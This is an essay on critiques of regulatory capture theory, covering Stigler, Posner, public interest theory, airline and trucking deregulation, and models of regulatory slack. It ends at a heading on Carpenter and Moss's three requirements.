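# Critiques of regulatory capture theory: public interest theory and the over-diagnosis of capture

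## Two theories of regulation and Posner's 1974 review of them

Regulatory capture is the process by which a government agency comes to serve the industry it regulates at the expense of the public. Most scholars who discuss it cite a 1971 article by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, although political scientists had described much the same thing in the 1950s. People have since alleged capture after bank failures, oil spills and mine explosions, and the idea now comes up in arguments over artificial intelligence. If an agency works for the industry, the public may be better off without the agency, and Carpenter and Moss (2014) observe in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars who find capture are especially likely to recommend deregulation.

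Critics of capture theory accept that capture happens, but they question how often it happens and how anyone would know. Richard Posner, a Chicago law professor who later became a federal judge, raised both questions in a 1974 review. He thought Stigler's theory was the best one available but found the support for it weak.

### What public interest theory predicts

Public interest theory is the view that governments regulate in response to public demand to correct inefficient or unfair market outcomes. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) wrote that lawyers of the time had inherited the theory from an older generation of economists, and that writers assumed it more often than they stated it. He counted taxes and subsidies as regulation, along with direct controls over prices and market entry.

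From 1887, when Congress passed the first Interstate Commerce Act to regulate the railroads, until the late 1950s, economists tended to assume that markets were fragile and that regulation cost almost nothing. These assumptions made the public interest theory easy to believe. Under them, any flaw in a market was reason enough to regulate it, and scholars could generally find some flaw behind a tariff or licensing law.

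Public interest theory makes testable predictions. Regulation should appear mainly in industries dominated by one or a few firms, where the danger of monopoly pricing is greatest, and in industries that impose large costs or benefits on third parties, as a factory does when its smoke drifts over the neighbours.

### Stigler's market for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler looked at what firms could gain from regulation. Only the state can lawfully coerce people, for example by taxing them or forbidding them to trade, and an industry that can use this power can profit from it. Stigler's central thesis was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and believed that the same theory would explain them.

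Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing with legal force. He argued that cash is seldom the most attractive, because a subsidy draws in new firms that then claim a share. His example was the oil import quota system, which by his figures cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. He reasoned that refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every newcomer.

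Stigler explains why voters put up with this by pointing to the cost of information. A shopper choosing between a train and a plane bears the consequences and so has reason to compare them. A voter faces hundreds of issues at once, most of little personal concern, and has one vote among millions. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a licensing law keeps new firms out of the furniture-removal trade, and the higher prices cost each of 10 million households $3 a year, or $30 million in total. The 20 firms already in the trade each earn an extra $1 million in rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay. The firms therefore gain $20 million, and the other $10 million benefits nobody.

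A householder who spent one evening studying the law would use more than $3 worth of time, with almost no chance of changing the outcome. A firm could put $100,000 a year into lobbying and campaign contributions and still keep $900,000 of the gain. Twenty such firms would have $2 million a year to spend on friendly legislators. The households lose even though they have $10 million more at stake than the firms do.

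Both sides also face the free-rider problem, the temptation to let others pay for a benefit, such as a favourable law, that one will enjoy anyway. A household would get its $3 back after repeal whether or not it had joined the campaign. One removal firm might leave the lobbying to the other 19 and save $100,000. But the other firms would notice and might stop paying too, whereas nobody would notice one absent household among 10 million. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the economist Mancur Olson had worked out this logic in 1965. Stigler's contribution was to apply it to regulation. He wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and he offered only as a plausible conjecture the idea that concentrated industries could invest more in getting laws passed.

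Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law. The first was the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroad hauls were long (trucks competed mainly on short ones) and where the roads were good. The data fit these predictions, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The second was occupational licensing. Stigler tested whether states licensed an occupation earlier when its members were numerous and lived in large cities, which should make them politically stronger. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, often with the wrong sign, and Stigler wrote that the results were "not robust".

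### Posner against public interest theory

Posner first objected that regulation does not occur where public interest theory predicts. He reported that about fifteen years of research, mostly by economists, had found no positive relation between regulation and either monopoly or effects on third parties. He wrote that few serious students of the airline industry believed anything peculiar to air travel required the government to fix fares and control entry, and he said the same of trucking, taxis, stockbroking and ocean shipping.

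A defender of the theory can reply that legislatures meant well and agencies bungled the job. Posner answered that the groups that pushed for regulation had often wanted the very results that critics deplored. The railroads supported the 1887 Act, which restricted price discrimination, because secret discounts to favoured customers were undermining their cartels. American Telephone and Telegraph pressed for state regulation of telephone service to end competition. Posner conceded that such evidence was not decisive, since other groups had backed the same laws. He also found the evidence of bungling weak. Critics argued, for instance, that agencies must employ second-rate people because they pay less than private firms. But agency experience raises later earnings in private practice, so the job may be worth as much in total as a better-paid one.

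Posner found another version of the defence more persuasive. Legislatures sometimes give agencies tasks that nobody could perform, such as measuring a utility's true costs and holding its prices to them. Agencies are also hard to supervise. Legislators must bargain with each other to get anything done, and bargaining gets much harder as their number grows, so a busy legislature cannot solve the problem by adding members. Instead, it delegates more and checks less. It watches a new agency closely at first, but the agency drifts as the legislature's attention moves elsewhere. Posner saw that this explanation, which assumes honest and public-spirited officials, predicts the same decline with age that some capture theorists predict, so an observer who sees only the decline cannot tell which explanation is true.

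The objection Posner pressed hardest was that public interest theory lacked a mechanism. Economists can explain how self-interested buying and selling in a market moves resources to their best use, but nobody had given a comparable account of how a public wish for good policy becomes a statute. Voting alone does not explain it. Suppose a bill would give each of 51 voters $10 and cost each of the other 49 voters $20. A majority has reason to vote for the bill, even though the losses total $980 and the gains only $510.

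Posner considered two ways around the problem. The economist Ronald Coase had suggested that people may refrain from voting to exploit their neighbours for moral reasons, even though they bargain hard in shops. Posner himself suggested that politicians have some monopoly power, because two parties dominate American elections and new ones have trouble getting started. Politicians may use part of that power to impose their own idea of the public good, in which case some policies do follow the public interest, at least as politicians conceive it. He presented both ideas as possibilities and did not test them.

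### Capture as conquest

In its older form, capture theory is the political scientists' view that agencies gradually come to serve the industries they regulate. Samuel Huntington made this argument about the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the railroad regulator, in 1952. Marver Bernstein extended it to regulatory commissions in general in a 1955 book that described their life cycle. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014), published forty years after his review, Posner lists the cycle's four phases: gestation, youth, a maturity in which the agency loses its vigour, and a debilitated old age.

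Both men drew on an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the 1887 Act. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will incline to "the business and railroad view of things". As Carpenter and Moss say, however, the letter records one interested party's prediction, which is not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

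Posner complained in 1974 that the political scientists had a hypothesis but no underlying theory. They did not explain why only the regulated firms could win over an agency, when customers also have a stake in its decisions and might capture it themselves. Nor did they explain why an industry could take over an existing agency but never obtain a new one designed to serve it, or why an industry strong enough to subdue an agency that Congress had set up to control it had not stopped Congress from creating the agency. Posner thought the industry was better described as bargaining with the agency than as conquering it.

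He added three bodies of evidence that run against the theory:

- **The origins of the ICC.** The life-cycle story needs an agency that begins pure and ends corrupt. Research by historians and economists suggested that a major purpose of the 1887 Act was to shore up the railroads' cartels. Later amendments seem to have been less favourable to the railroads, if anything. The Hepburn Act, for one, gave the ICC power to set maximum rates. The order of events is the reverse of the predicted one.
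- **Agencies with rival clients.** By 1974 the ICC regulated railroads, truckers and barge lines, which competed for the same freight. A theory that says "the industry" wins cannot say which of them the ICC will favour. The same difficulty arises inside a single industry, for example between the large national airlines and the small local ones.
- **Customers who win.** Agencies often promote the interests of customer groups. In an article of 1971 Posner had argued that familiar features of utility regulation, such as a carrier's duty to serve all comers and the controls on abandoning a service, make most sense as favours to politically effective customers. The regulated firms got some monopoly profit, the organised customers got cheaper or better service, and unorganised consumers paid for both.

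Only the second of these points is purely logical. The first depends on a reading of railroad history, and the third on Posner's own interpretation of the rules. Weingast (1978), in a Caltech thesis, compared different models' predictions of how Congress would fund agencies with how it had actually funded several of them. The results were tentative, but they showed the influence of groups other than producers. They counted against both the life-cycle model and the idea that legislatures design agencies as cartels from the start, which is closer to Stigler's view.

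### An improvement that explains too much

Posner named Stigler's version the economic theory of regulation, and the name stuck. It treats regulation as a good that interest groups demand and self-interested politicians supply. Posner preferred it because it does not assume that agencies start out serving the public, and because it allows for capture by groups other than the regulated firms. His main reason was that it uses cartel theory to explain which groups should win. Regulation that blocks entry or sets minimum prices has the same effect as a cartel, so the industries that gain most from a cartel should want such regulation most. The costs of organising are also similar, and they fall when the members are few and want the same thing.

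Farmers, barbers and textile makers get a great deal of protection, although cartel theory alone implies that highly concentrated industries should get the most. Posner's explanation was that scattered trades need the state more because they cannot run a private cartel, and that they have more votes to offer. But if having more members can both help and hinder a group, the theory needs to specify the size at which a group is most effective, which it doesn't do.

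He made the point with two imaginary industries that differ only in their number of firms. The first has 10, each of which pays $1,000 to the trade association, for a budget of $10,000. The second has 10,000. Free riding might make it impossible to collect $1,000 from each, but $1 each raises the same $10,000, and even if half refuse, the rest need to pay only $2. So a theorist can say that a small industry succeeded because it was cohesive and a large one because it had many members. If either fails, the theorist can say that the small industry had little need of regulation or that the large one suffered from free riders.

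The car industry had few firms and many employees who could vote. Posner had once thought the theory predicted political success for such an industry, yet carmakers failed to prevent costly rules on safety and emissions. He now saw that this did not refute the theory, because an industry with few firms can collude privately and so has less reason to invest in politics. He called the theory "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it".

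In a 1975 note, which Carpenter and Moss quote, Stigler wrote that a contradiction of his theory would arise if a group with larger benefits and lower costs of political action lost to a group with smaller benefits and higher costs. This is a fair answer in principle and shows that the theory is not empty, but the test depends on measuring the benefits and political costs before looking at who won. Nobody knows how to do that for Posner's two industries, because the theory does not specify whether 10 firms or 10,000 have the lower cost of political action. Sam Peltzman and Gary Becker, both of Chicago, later made the theory's assumptions more exact by turning it into formal models in which several groups compete for influence.

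Posner also objected to the extreme form of the theory, in which every law is the work of an interest group. It implies that a society that knows about interest groups can never build institutions to resist them. He found this hard to believe, given that the US Constitution provides for independent judges and requires compensation when the government takes property. A defender could answer that the interest group in such cases is everybody, but Posner said this would turn the theory into public interest theory under another name.

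### The evidence in 1974

Many case studies had shown that regulation benefited some group at the public's expense. Posner argued that these support any interest-group theory equally well. To support Stigler's in particular, a study would have to show that the theory predicts the winner from the group's size, stakes and organisation. He knew of three such attempts: Stigler's two, on trucks and on licensing, and one by Charles McPherson on tariffs. Only the truck study clearly supported the theory.

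Even that result has another possible explanation, which Carpenter proposed much later and Carrigan and Coglianese report. Thinly populated states have longer railroad hauls because goods must travel farther, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads. A legislature that cared only about safety might therefore have set the same limits that Stigler attributed to the railroads.

Posner also objected to how researchers chose their cases. Nobody had drawn a random sample of recent laws and asked how many the theory could explain. Researchers picked cases that seemed at first glance to fit the theory, then confirmed that they did, though he exempted the truck study from this criticism. Nobody had studied industries that sought protection and failed, or that never sought it. Congress had also passed laws on truth in lending, packaging, car safety and pollution that were not obviously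 the work of any interest group, and the theory's supporters had largely ignored them.

Posner could have extended this criticism to his own argument against public interest theory, which cited the same case studies he used to support the economic theory. A few selected cases can show that some regulation has no basis in market failure, but not that regulation in general is unrelated to market failure, as he had claimed. The laws on pollution and car safety fit that claim poorly.

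Some findings did not fit the economic theory well. Several studies had concluded that price ceilings on public utilities had little or no effect on prices. The theory as it stood did not predict that agencies would deceive the public, so it could not explain the ceilings as a way to hide the industry's control. Nor did it explain why legislatures would choose wasteful ways to reward the groups they favored. Stigler had explained the oil quotas by the risk that newcomers would claim a share of any cash payments. Posner rejected this explanation because the government could have limited the payments to companies already in business.

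Researchers were also quick to dismiss official reasons, as they did with the quotas. The stated purpose was national defence, which Stigler had joked would raise a laugh at the Petroleum Club. He also argued that a tariff would have protected domestic supply just as well while sending the money to the Treasury. Posner was writing shortly after the Arab oil embargo, when reducing dependence on foreign oil seemed a more serious aim. He thought the tariff argument proved only that the motives might have been mixed.

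Advocates of nearly every regulation say that it serves the public. If the economic theory is right, this talk is uninformative and often misleading, yet people still spend resources on it. Posner supposed that it must work by making it harder for voters to learn how a law affects them. Fraud flourishes where buyers cannot easily judge a product and have little time to try, and legislation fits that description well. He thought economists might develop this idea into a rigorous account of how regulation meant for the public fails, but in 1974 it was only a suggestion.

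Posner concluded that neither theory had substantial empirical support or was yet precise enough to test properly. His review does not defend public interest theory, though later writers have sometimes used it for that purpose. He expected the economic theory to improve, because the assumption of rational self-interest had already worked well in other areas outside the market. He presented this as a reason to pursue the theory, not as evidence that it was correct.

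### Posner's later view of the word

By 2014 Posner had doubts about the term "regulatory capture" and used it only for the subversion of an agency by the firms it regulates. The word implies a conflict, he wrote, in which the firms have made war on the agency and won. He did not apply it to laws that a legislature intends from the outset to benefit an industry. In 1974 he had objected that the image of conquest described regulation poorly, but he now accepted it as the meaning of the word. By this definition, much of what Stigler described is not capture. For example, if the railroads did get state legislatures to pass weight limits on trucks, they did so without subverting an agency.

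He also thought that changes in regulation had made the concept outdated. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in which the chapter appeared, reports that he suggested scholars might retire the term for the sake of clarity. The agencies that Stigler's generation studied each supervised one industry and could plausibly be seen as managing its cartel. The important new agencies since the 1970s, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, each deal with a subject that cuts across industries. Firms mostly try to weaken these agencies' rules to save money, and few want to use them against competitors. The book's editors, Moss and Carpenter, agree in *Conclusion* that regulation has changed in this way, but they keep the term. They define capture more broadly, to include cases where an industry gets rules weakened or repealed against the public interest as well as cases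 where it uses them to shut out rivals.

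## Airline and trucking deregulation against the industries' wishes

Within a decade of Stigler's article, Congress removed most of the powers of two agencies that economists had described as cartel managers. It passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978 and the Motor Carrier Act in 1980, which covered trucking. Most of the protected firms and their unions fought these laws and lost. Their defeat needs explaining if industries generally obtain regulation and keep it for their own benefit.

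### What the agencies controlled

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, report that the CAB let the sixteen existing national airlines keep their routes and never admitted another. An airline that wanted to enter a competitor's route had to show that it would not harm that competitor. Twenty-three of the 100 largest routes were effectively monopolies in 1958, and another 57 had only two sizable airlines.

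The CAB had no say over flights within a single state, so critics could compare fares on those flights with the fares it regulated. In 1974 Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $18.75 to fly the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles, while CAB-regulated airlines charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington. In *Air Transportation Deregulation*, Elizabeth Bailey, an economist who joined the CAB in 1977, attributes much of the gap to how the airlines used their planes. Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60% of them, while American Airlines put in 121 and filled 55%. The same aircraft therefore carried about 95 passengers in California and about 67 under federal regulation.

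The ICC began to regulate trucking in 1935, restricting entry and controlling rates. A 1948 law let trucking firms set rates jointly, through regional bureaus, without fear of antitrust prosecution. *An Elephants' Graveyard* (Langlois 2021) explains that the railroads had asked for trucking regulation to protect themselves, but the truckers got most of the benefit. In the mid-1970s, an ICC route licence was worth about half a million dollars (in 1982 prices), a rough measure of the value of protection from newcomers. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, took a large share of the rents in wages.

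The 1978 act phased out control of entry and fares by January 1983 and abolished the CAB by 1985. It left safety regulation alone and kept a subsidy for flights to small communities. The 1980 act was milder. It largely wrote into law changes that reformers at the ICC had already begun, and the ICC survived until 1995. Even so, the number of licensed carriers rose from 17,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 in 1990, and the market value of a licence fell to nothing.

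### Who fought and who broke ranks

The large airlines and their unions were the main opponents of airline deregulation. Small towns feared losing their flights. Airport operators feared for their credit because they borrowed against long leases with the established airlines.

The airlines were divided over deregulation. United, the largest, resented the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) for keeping it out of new markets and making it stay in old ones. Alfred Kahn, an economist who chaired the CAB in 1977 and 1978, writes in *Deregulation* that the reform "owed a great deal" to United's unhappiness. The industry's opposition then splintered and eventually gave way, according to Borenstein and Rose.

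Congress had deregulated air cargo first, in November 1977, and interest-group theories explain that case easily because a few firms stood to gain a great deal and nobody organised against them. CAB rules limited Federal Express to small planes, so it sometimes had to send several along the same route at the same time. It and the other all-cargo airlines lobbied for reform, while the passenger airlines, which carried freight in their holds, were busy with the passenger bill and stayed silent.

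The trucking industry and the Teamsters lobbied hard against the Motor Carrier Act of 1980. For years, their allies in Congress had only needed to block change. Langlois describes how Presidents Ford and Carter changed this by appointing members of the Interstate Commerce Commission who favoured deregulation. Once the commission began to loosen the rules, the truckers' allies needed a new law to stop it, and Carter threatened to veto any bill that did not deregulate enough.

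### Levine's case for a corrected mistake

Michael Levine, a law professor, drew attention to the California airlines in 1965 and later served on the CAB's senior staff under Kahn, so he had a stake in how people understood the reform. In *Revisionism Revised?* (1981), he argued that the reform gave scholars reason to take public interest theory seriously again.

To do this he needed a definition of the public interest. He accepted that no formal one was available, partly because Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining individual preferences into a social ranking can meet a few reasonable conditions. Levine used three informal tests instead:

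- **Efficiency:** whether the policy increases total output.
- **Distribution:** whether it moves wealth towards people widely regarded as deserving, or away from people widely regarded as undeserving.
- **Process:** whether the government acted through procedures that people accept as fair, which rules out bribery and secret influence.

A regulation that raises output and helps a deserving group is in the public interest if the process was fair, but one that reduces output to enrich a group with no special claim is not. Levine admitted that policies that are efficient but unfair, or fair but inefficient, are much harder to judge.

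Public interest theory then predicts that Congress will enact a regulation that fails the first two tests only if it makes a mistake or is misled, and that such a regulation will not last. Levine thought airline regulation fit this prediction. But the CAB lasted more than forty years, and he set no limit on how long a mistake could survive. His theory is therefore open to Posner's earlier complaint about Stigler's theory, that almost any outcome can be reconciled with it.

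The evidence against the rival theories is stronger. If officials gain by handing out routes and fares, they should want more control, yet Congress and the CAB gave theirs up. Flights to small towns, once funded by a hidden charge in the fares on busy routes, were now funded by an explicit subsidy that taxpayers could see. The main beneficiaries were the many passengers who flew too rarely to organise. Frequent business travellers, who were better placed to organise, may even have lost, because everyone's high fares had funded the frequent, half-empty flights they liked. The industry, which was rich and well organised, had opposed the change.

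Most surprisingly, the CAB itself, after some initial resistance, promoted both deregulation and its own abolition. Levine argued that interest-group theories cannot explain this by saying that Kahn was an unusual regulator with a university post to go back to. Those theories treat the character of regulators as a product of political pressure, so an industry that controls an agency should also get regulators who suit it. Kahn's predecessor, John Robson, and his successor, Marvin Cohen, were practising lawyers with no such post, and both supported reform. The career staff, who had been sceptical, came to support it too.

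Levine's alternative begins in 1938, during the Depression, when airlines were failing yet new firms kept trying to enter. Congress saw these firms as mistaken optimists who would drain money from the pioneers, although a modern economist would say they saw a bright future for a new technology. Trucking regulation was only three years old, so its long-term effects were unknown. Congress believed the industry's warnings and expected an expert agency to secure most of the benefits of competition without the bankruptcies. The senator who managed the bill denied that it would freeze out new competitors. Scholars later showed that unregulated airlines charged less, and Congress corrected the error.

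Levine preferred this explanation because it was simpler than supposing that an entire government had conspired to enrich the airlines while claiming to serve the public. That is a fair point about motives, but a sincere Congress can still pass a law that an industry has asked for. Levine later gave the industry a larger role. In *Why Weren't the Airlines Reregulated?* (2006), he wrote that the history of the 1938 law was consistent with the economic theory of regulation, since the major airlines had already benefited from informal government help and then lobbied for the law.

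Levine also warned in 1981 that rejecting capture theory does not establish public interest theory. Another scholar had used the same events to argue that agencies serve neither industry nor the public and work mainly to preserve their own power. Levine thought the CAB's support for its own abolition counted against that theory too, but his warning applies to any argument by elimination. One could also repair the economic theory by supposing that research and better education had made it easier for voters to learn what regulation cost them.

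### Ideas and political leadership

In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) asked how a diffuse public interest had beaten powerful firms and unions in airlines, trucking and telecommunications. They accepted that industries had captured the agencies. They argued that deregulation followed because economists had made a persuasive case for it, politicians had taken it up, and reform-minded appointees had shown that it worked before Congress voted. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, quotes their conclusion that by the end of the 1970s "capture was nowhere in sight".

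Stephen Breyer, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, organised Senator Edward Kennedy's 1975 hearings around three questions: whether fares were too high, whether the CAB had blocked entry, and whether reform would hurt small communities. The staff looked for explanations other than CAB regulation for the gap between California's fares and the CAB's. Neither the weather nor the number of passengers on each route explained it. The airlines' trade association could account for only about $6 of the $20 to $30 difference on most routes.

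This account does not require politicians to be selfless. Inflation was high in the 1970s, and a senator or president could win credit by promising lower prices. Bailey borrows a model from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, in which a political entrepreneur takes up the cause of scattered consumers against a concentrated interest. The model drops the assumption that people must organise before their interests can influence policy.

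The ideas behind airline deregulation came from the left as well as from free-market economists. *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* (2020) traces them partly to the left-wing movements of the 1960s, which distrusted bureaucracy and its ties to big business.

The argument that trucking needed no regulation cannot by itself explain why deregulation succeeded in 1980, because the same argument had failed for decades. Moore writes in *Rail and Truck Reform* that economists began making it almost as soon as the 1935 law passed. Every president since Eisenhower had also favoured deregulating trucking. Inflation and new appointments may have made the difference, or the industries may have had less left to defend.

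### Peltzman's reply

Sam Peltzman took the second view. In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), he judged the theory by whether deregulation had occurred in the industries where the theory predicted it. He relied on two extensions of Stigler's work, one of them his own.

In Stigler's version of capture theory, the best-organised producers generally win. In Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), the politician balances groups against each other. A politician who gives an industry the full monopoly price loses its customers' votes, and can do better by holding the price somewhat lower and using part of the profit to please some of them. This explains the favours to customers that Posner had cited against capture theory. Railroads, for example, accepted running unprofitable passenger trains as long as other rules protected them.

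Gary Becker's 1983 article added a limit on how far regulation will favor producers. When regulation raises a price, customers lose more than producers gain, and economists call the difference a deadweight loss. In the earlier example of the furniture-removal trade, households lost $30 million a year and the firms gained $20 million. Suppose a further price rise would bring the firms another $5 million but cost households another $15 million. Each extra dollar for the firms would provoke more opposition than the last, until the politician stopped raising the price. Becker also concluded that regulation is more likely where a market works badly, because officials can then help producers at less cost to consumers. Public interest theory makes much the same prediction, so finding regulation in such markets does not show which theory is right.

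The extended theory predicts that regulation will end when it no longer produces enough rent to be worth defending. Airline rent could disappear even while fares stayed high, because the CAB fixed fares but could not limit the number of flights. Airlines therefore competed for passengers by flying more often. Most of the passengers an airline gained from an extra flight came from its rivals, who added flights in turn. Planes flew emptier, so the cost per passenger rose. In *Summary of the Papers*, an account of Peltzman's article and the discussion that followed it, Baily (1989) reports that the average load factor, the share of seats filled, fell from 63% in the 1950s to 48% in the early 1970s.

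Suppose it costs $50 to fly one seat over a certain route. With 63% of the seats filled, the cost per passenger is $50 divided by 0.63, or about $79. At 48%, it is about $104. If the CAB has fixed the fare at $105, the airline's profit per passenger falls from about $26 to less than $1. Raising the fare would not help for long, because the airlines would spend the new profit on more flights. Each time the CAB raised fares, load factors fell again and the cost per passenger rose to match.

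Peltzman estimated that regulation had been worth about 10% of revenue to the airlines and their employees until the late 1960s, but that by 1978 the companies were getting nothing from it. He conceded that the unions may still have been gaining, but he gave more weight to the companies and concluded that the case fit the theory.

Railroads fit this explanation even better. Regulation had once protected them, but trucks took much of their traffic, and by the early 1970s several had gone bankrupt while regulation still restricted them. The railroads then asked for deregulation and got it in 1980. Peltzman made a similar argument about stockbrokers and banks. Large investors found ways around the brokers' fixed commissions, and when interest rates rose in the late 1960s, savers began withdrawing money from banks that could not legally pay the market rate.

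Trucking did not fit the theory, because unionised workers earned a premium of more than 30% over comparable wages, and the premium was growing when Congress deregulated the industry. The trucking companies were doing less well, since they too had competed away some of their gains, but Peltzman did not think this was enough to reconcile the case with the theory. He added that public interest theory explained the case no better, because trucking had shown little sign of market failure when regulation began and its technology had not changed by the time regulation ended.

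For long-distance telephone service, Peltzman favoured the older view. AT&T's monopoly had made some sense while calls travelled by cable, but microwave transmission let smaller companies offer the same service cheaply. Regulators let one of them, MCI, compete in 1969. The economic theory explains this decision only if regulators already saw that the monopoly's rents would disappear, and Peltzman doubted that they were so farsighted.

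Peltzman was less strict about oil. Regulation had kept domestic oil prices up for decades, then held them down after the oil-exporting countries raised world prices in the 1970s. He counted this as consistent with the theory, because a sudden windfall had upset the balance between producers and consumers. But if both high and low prices can confirm the theory, the case does little to support it. Trucking is better evidence that the theory can be tested, because Peltzman reported that the result there went against it.

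### Were the rents really disappearing?

Levine and the economist Roger Noll disputed Peltzman's facts at the meeting where he presented his article. They said the gains from regulation in airlines and telecommunications had been rising, not falling, when deregulation came. They also pointed out that railroads had been losing money for years before they were deregulated, so the theory still has to explain why deregulation took so long. Noll added that Peltzman had tested his theory against only one rival and had ignored a large literature on how voting rules shape regulation.

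The airline figures partly support both sides. According to Kahn's *Is it Time to Re-regulate the Airline Industry?*, the national airlines earned an average return on equity of only 3% in the first half of the 1970s, but 1978 and 1979 were profitable years. The low returns suggest that the airlines' rents had gone by the middle of the decade, though the 1978 profits could mean they were coming back.

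Profit alone is also the wrong measure of what regulation was worth to an airline, because that depends on what the airline would have earned without it. If open competition would bring losses, a 3% return is worth defending. Most airlines did fight deregulation, which is hard to explain if regulation was worth nothing to them. Levine later judged that competition had damaged the interests of airlines, unions and suppliers, which suggests that the airlines had been right to worry. Peltzman's defenders can answer that managers who have never faced competition may overestimate its dangers, and that an industry with less at stake is easier to defeat even if it still objects.

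In 2006 Levine asked why the airlines had not sought protection again once they found out what competition cost them, as they should have if organised interests usually get the regulation they want. He explained that regulation had made the airlines alike, so they wanted the same things from Washington. Competition allowed them to follow different strategies, and a rule that helped one now hurt another. They could no longer agree on a programme, and deregulation was popular. Kahn had hoped for something like this while he was at the CAB, where he wanted to get "the airline eggs so scrambled" that nobody could unscramble them.

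This answer supports the economic theory for the years after 1978, because it attributes the industry's weakness to its difficulty in organising, as Stigler might have done. But it makes the industry's defeat in 1978 harder to explain. By Levine's account the airlines were still alike then, so they should have been at their most effective. United's defection explains part of the defeat, but one dissatisfied airline does not obviously outweigh the rest of the industry and its unions.

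### Facts that would decide between the accounts

The most useful evidence would be a year-by-year estimate of how much more each airline and its workers earned under regulation than they would have without it. If that gain had fallen close to zero before 1978, Peltzman's account would be much stronger. If it was large or rising, the airlines lost a fight that, according to the economic theory, they should have won. Studies that Borenstein and Rose review put the workers' gain at a modest 10 to 15% of wages, but some economists think this is too low because wages kept falling for years after deregulation.

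The order in which people changed sides also helps to test the two accounts. If Peltzman is right, the airlines whose protected routes had lost the most value should have dropped their opposition first, and members of Congress should have followed the airlines and unions in their own states. If Derthick and Quirk are right, members should have changed sides after the hearings and the early fare cuts, even where local employers still objected. Senator Howard Cannon, who chaired the committee responsible for aviation, was sceptical at first but later helped to pass the bill, and Levine took this as evidence for persuasion. That evidence is weakened by the fact that the airlines were no longer united when Cannon changed his mind.

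A fair test also needs industries that Congress did not deregulate. Peltzman examined only industries that had changed, so his cases cannot show how often regulation survives after its rents have gone. Kahn observed in 1990 that local telephone, gas and electricity service remained tightly regulated. Public interest theory would predict this, because competition was hardest to arrange in these businesses, but Becker's model also allows for it. A more informative case would be an industry with large rents, no market failure and equally damning research against its regulation, such as trucking, which Congress did deregulate.

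## How to tell capture from other causes

In 1981 Levine used airline deregulation to argue that public interest theory deserved another look. He and Jennifer Forrence drew on the same example in *Regulatory Capture, Public Interest and the Public Agenda* (1990) to combine that theory with capture theory. They treated each theory as true under certain conditions and tried to identify those conditions. Carpenter and Moss later addressed the narrower problem of how to prove capture in a particular case.

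### Slack and the public agenda

Levine and Forrence defined capture as a regulator adopting, for selfish reasons, a policy that would fail a public vote if everyone understood the issue and organising cost nothing. These reasons include winning electoral support and getting a well-paid job after leaving office.

An industry can gain from a rule without having captured anyone. In the earlier furniture-removal example, the licensing law protected existing firms at households' expense, and informed households would vote it down. An official who supported the law in the hope of a job with one of the firms would fit the definition of capture, but one who believed that licensing kept thieves out of the trade would only be mistaken. A different rule, requiring every remover to insure its customers' furniture, might burden small firms more than large ones, yet informed households might well approve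 of it.

Levine and Forrence's theory also allows for officials who want to serve the public, themselves or both, whereas Stigler's politicians supply regulation in return for support. Shapiro's *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012) cites their article as explaining public-interest outcomes by officials' concern for others.

How far officials can pursue their aims depends on slack, the room they have to depart from what the public would want because monitoring them takes time and effort. Hardly any householders read a licensing board's decisions, so its members can ignore householders' wishes and keep their posts. Slack shrinks when an issue reaches the public agenda, the short list of matters that voters, journalists and politicians are following at any one time. An accident, a scandal or a politician who sees votes in the issue can put it there. Reporters and rival candidates then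 monitor the board, so households need almost no effort to learn what it has done, and they do not have to organise.

Suppose the board decides each year how many removal licences to issue, and nobody outside the trade notices. Under the model, the result depends on who sits on the board. A self-interested member will favour the existing firms, because only they are watching and only they can offer a reward. A public-spirited member may issue more licences, or may pursue a policy that they think is good but the public would reject. If the price of moving house becomes an election issue, both kinds of member should make much the same decision, because voters would punish any other. So when the subject is obscure, decisions should tilt towards the industry and vary more from one official to another.

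Moss and Carpenter describe a study of mine-safety enforcement by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that public attention to mine safety and changes of political leadership affected enforcement in ways that industry influence could not explain. Croley (2000), in *Public Interest Regulation*, examined three federal initiatives that were hard to explain with interest-group theories, including air-quality standards for ozone and soot and an attempt to regulate tobacco. He gave much of the credit to officials' beliefs and to the legal procedures agencies must follow, which suggests that publicity is not the only check on an industry.

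Publicity does not make voters well informed, however. After a frightening accident, they may demand a rule they would reject if they knew its cost, and an official with no slack will adopt it. The theory also needs a measure of prominence that researchers can apply before they know the result. Otherwise, they can explain any public victory by saying the issue must have been prominent.

If slack matters this much, scholars should look for capture where few people are watching. Engstrom makes this argument about the US government in *Corralling Capture*. An agency that writes a general rule must publish a proposal and take comments, which alerts opponents. Decisions in individual cases attract less notice, and courts generally cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. Engstrom's example is the lawsuits that private citizens bring on the government's behalf over fraud against it. In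 2011 there were more than 600, and they recovered $3 billion. The Justice Department decides which to join, but even its overseers in Congress had no general picture of its choices until Engstrom compiled a large dataset.

### Carpenter and Moss's three requirements

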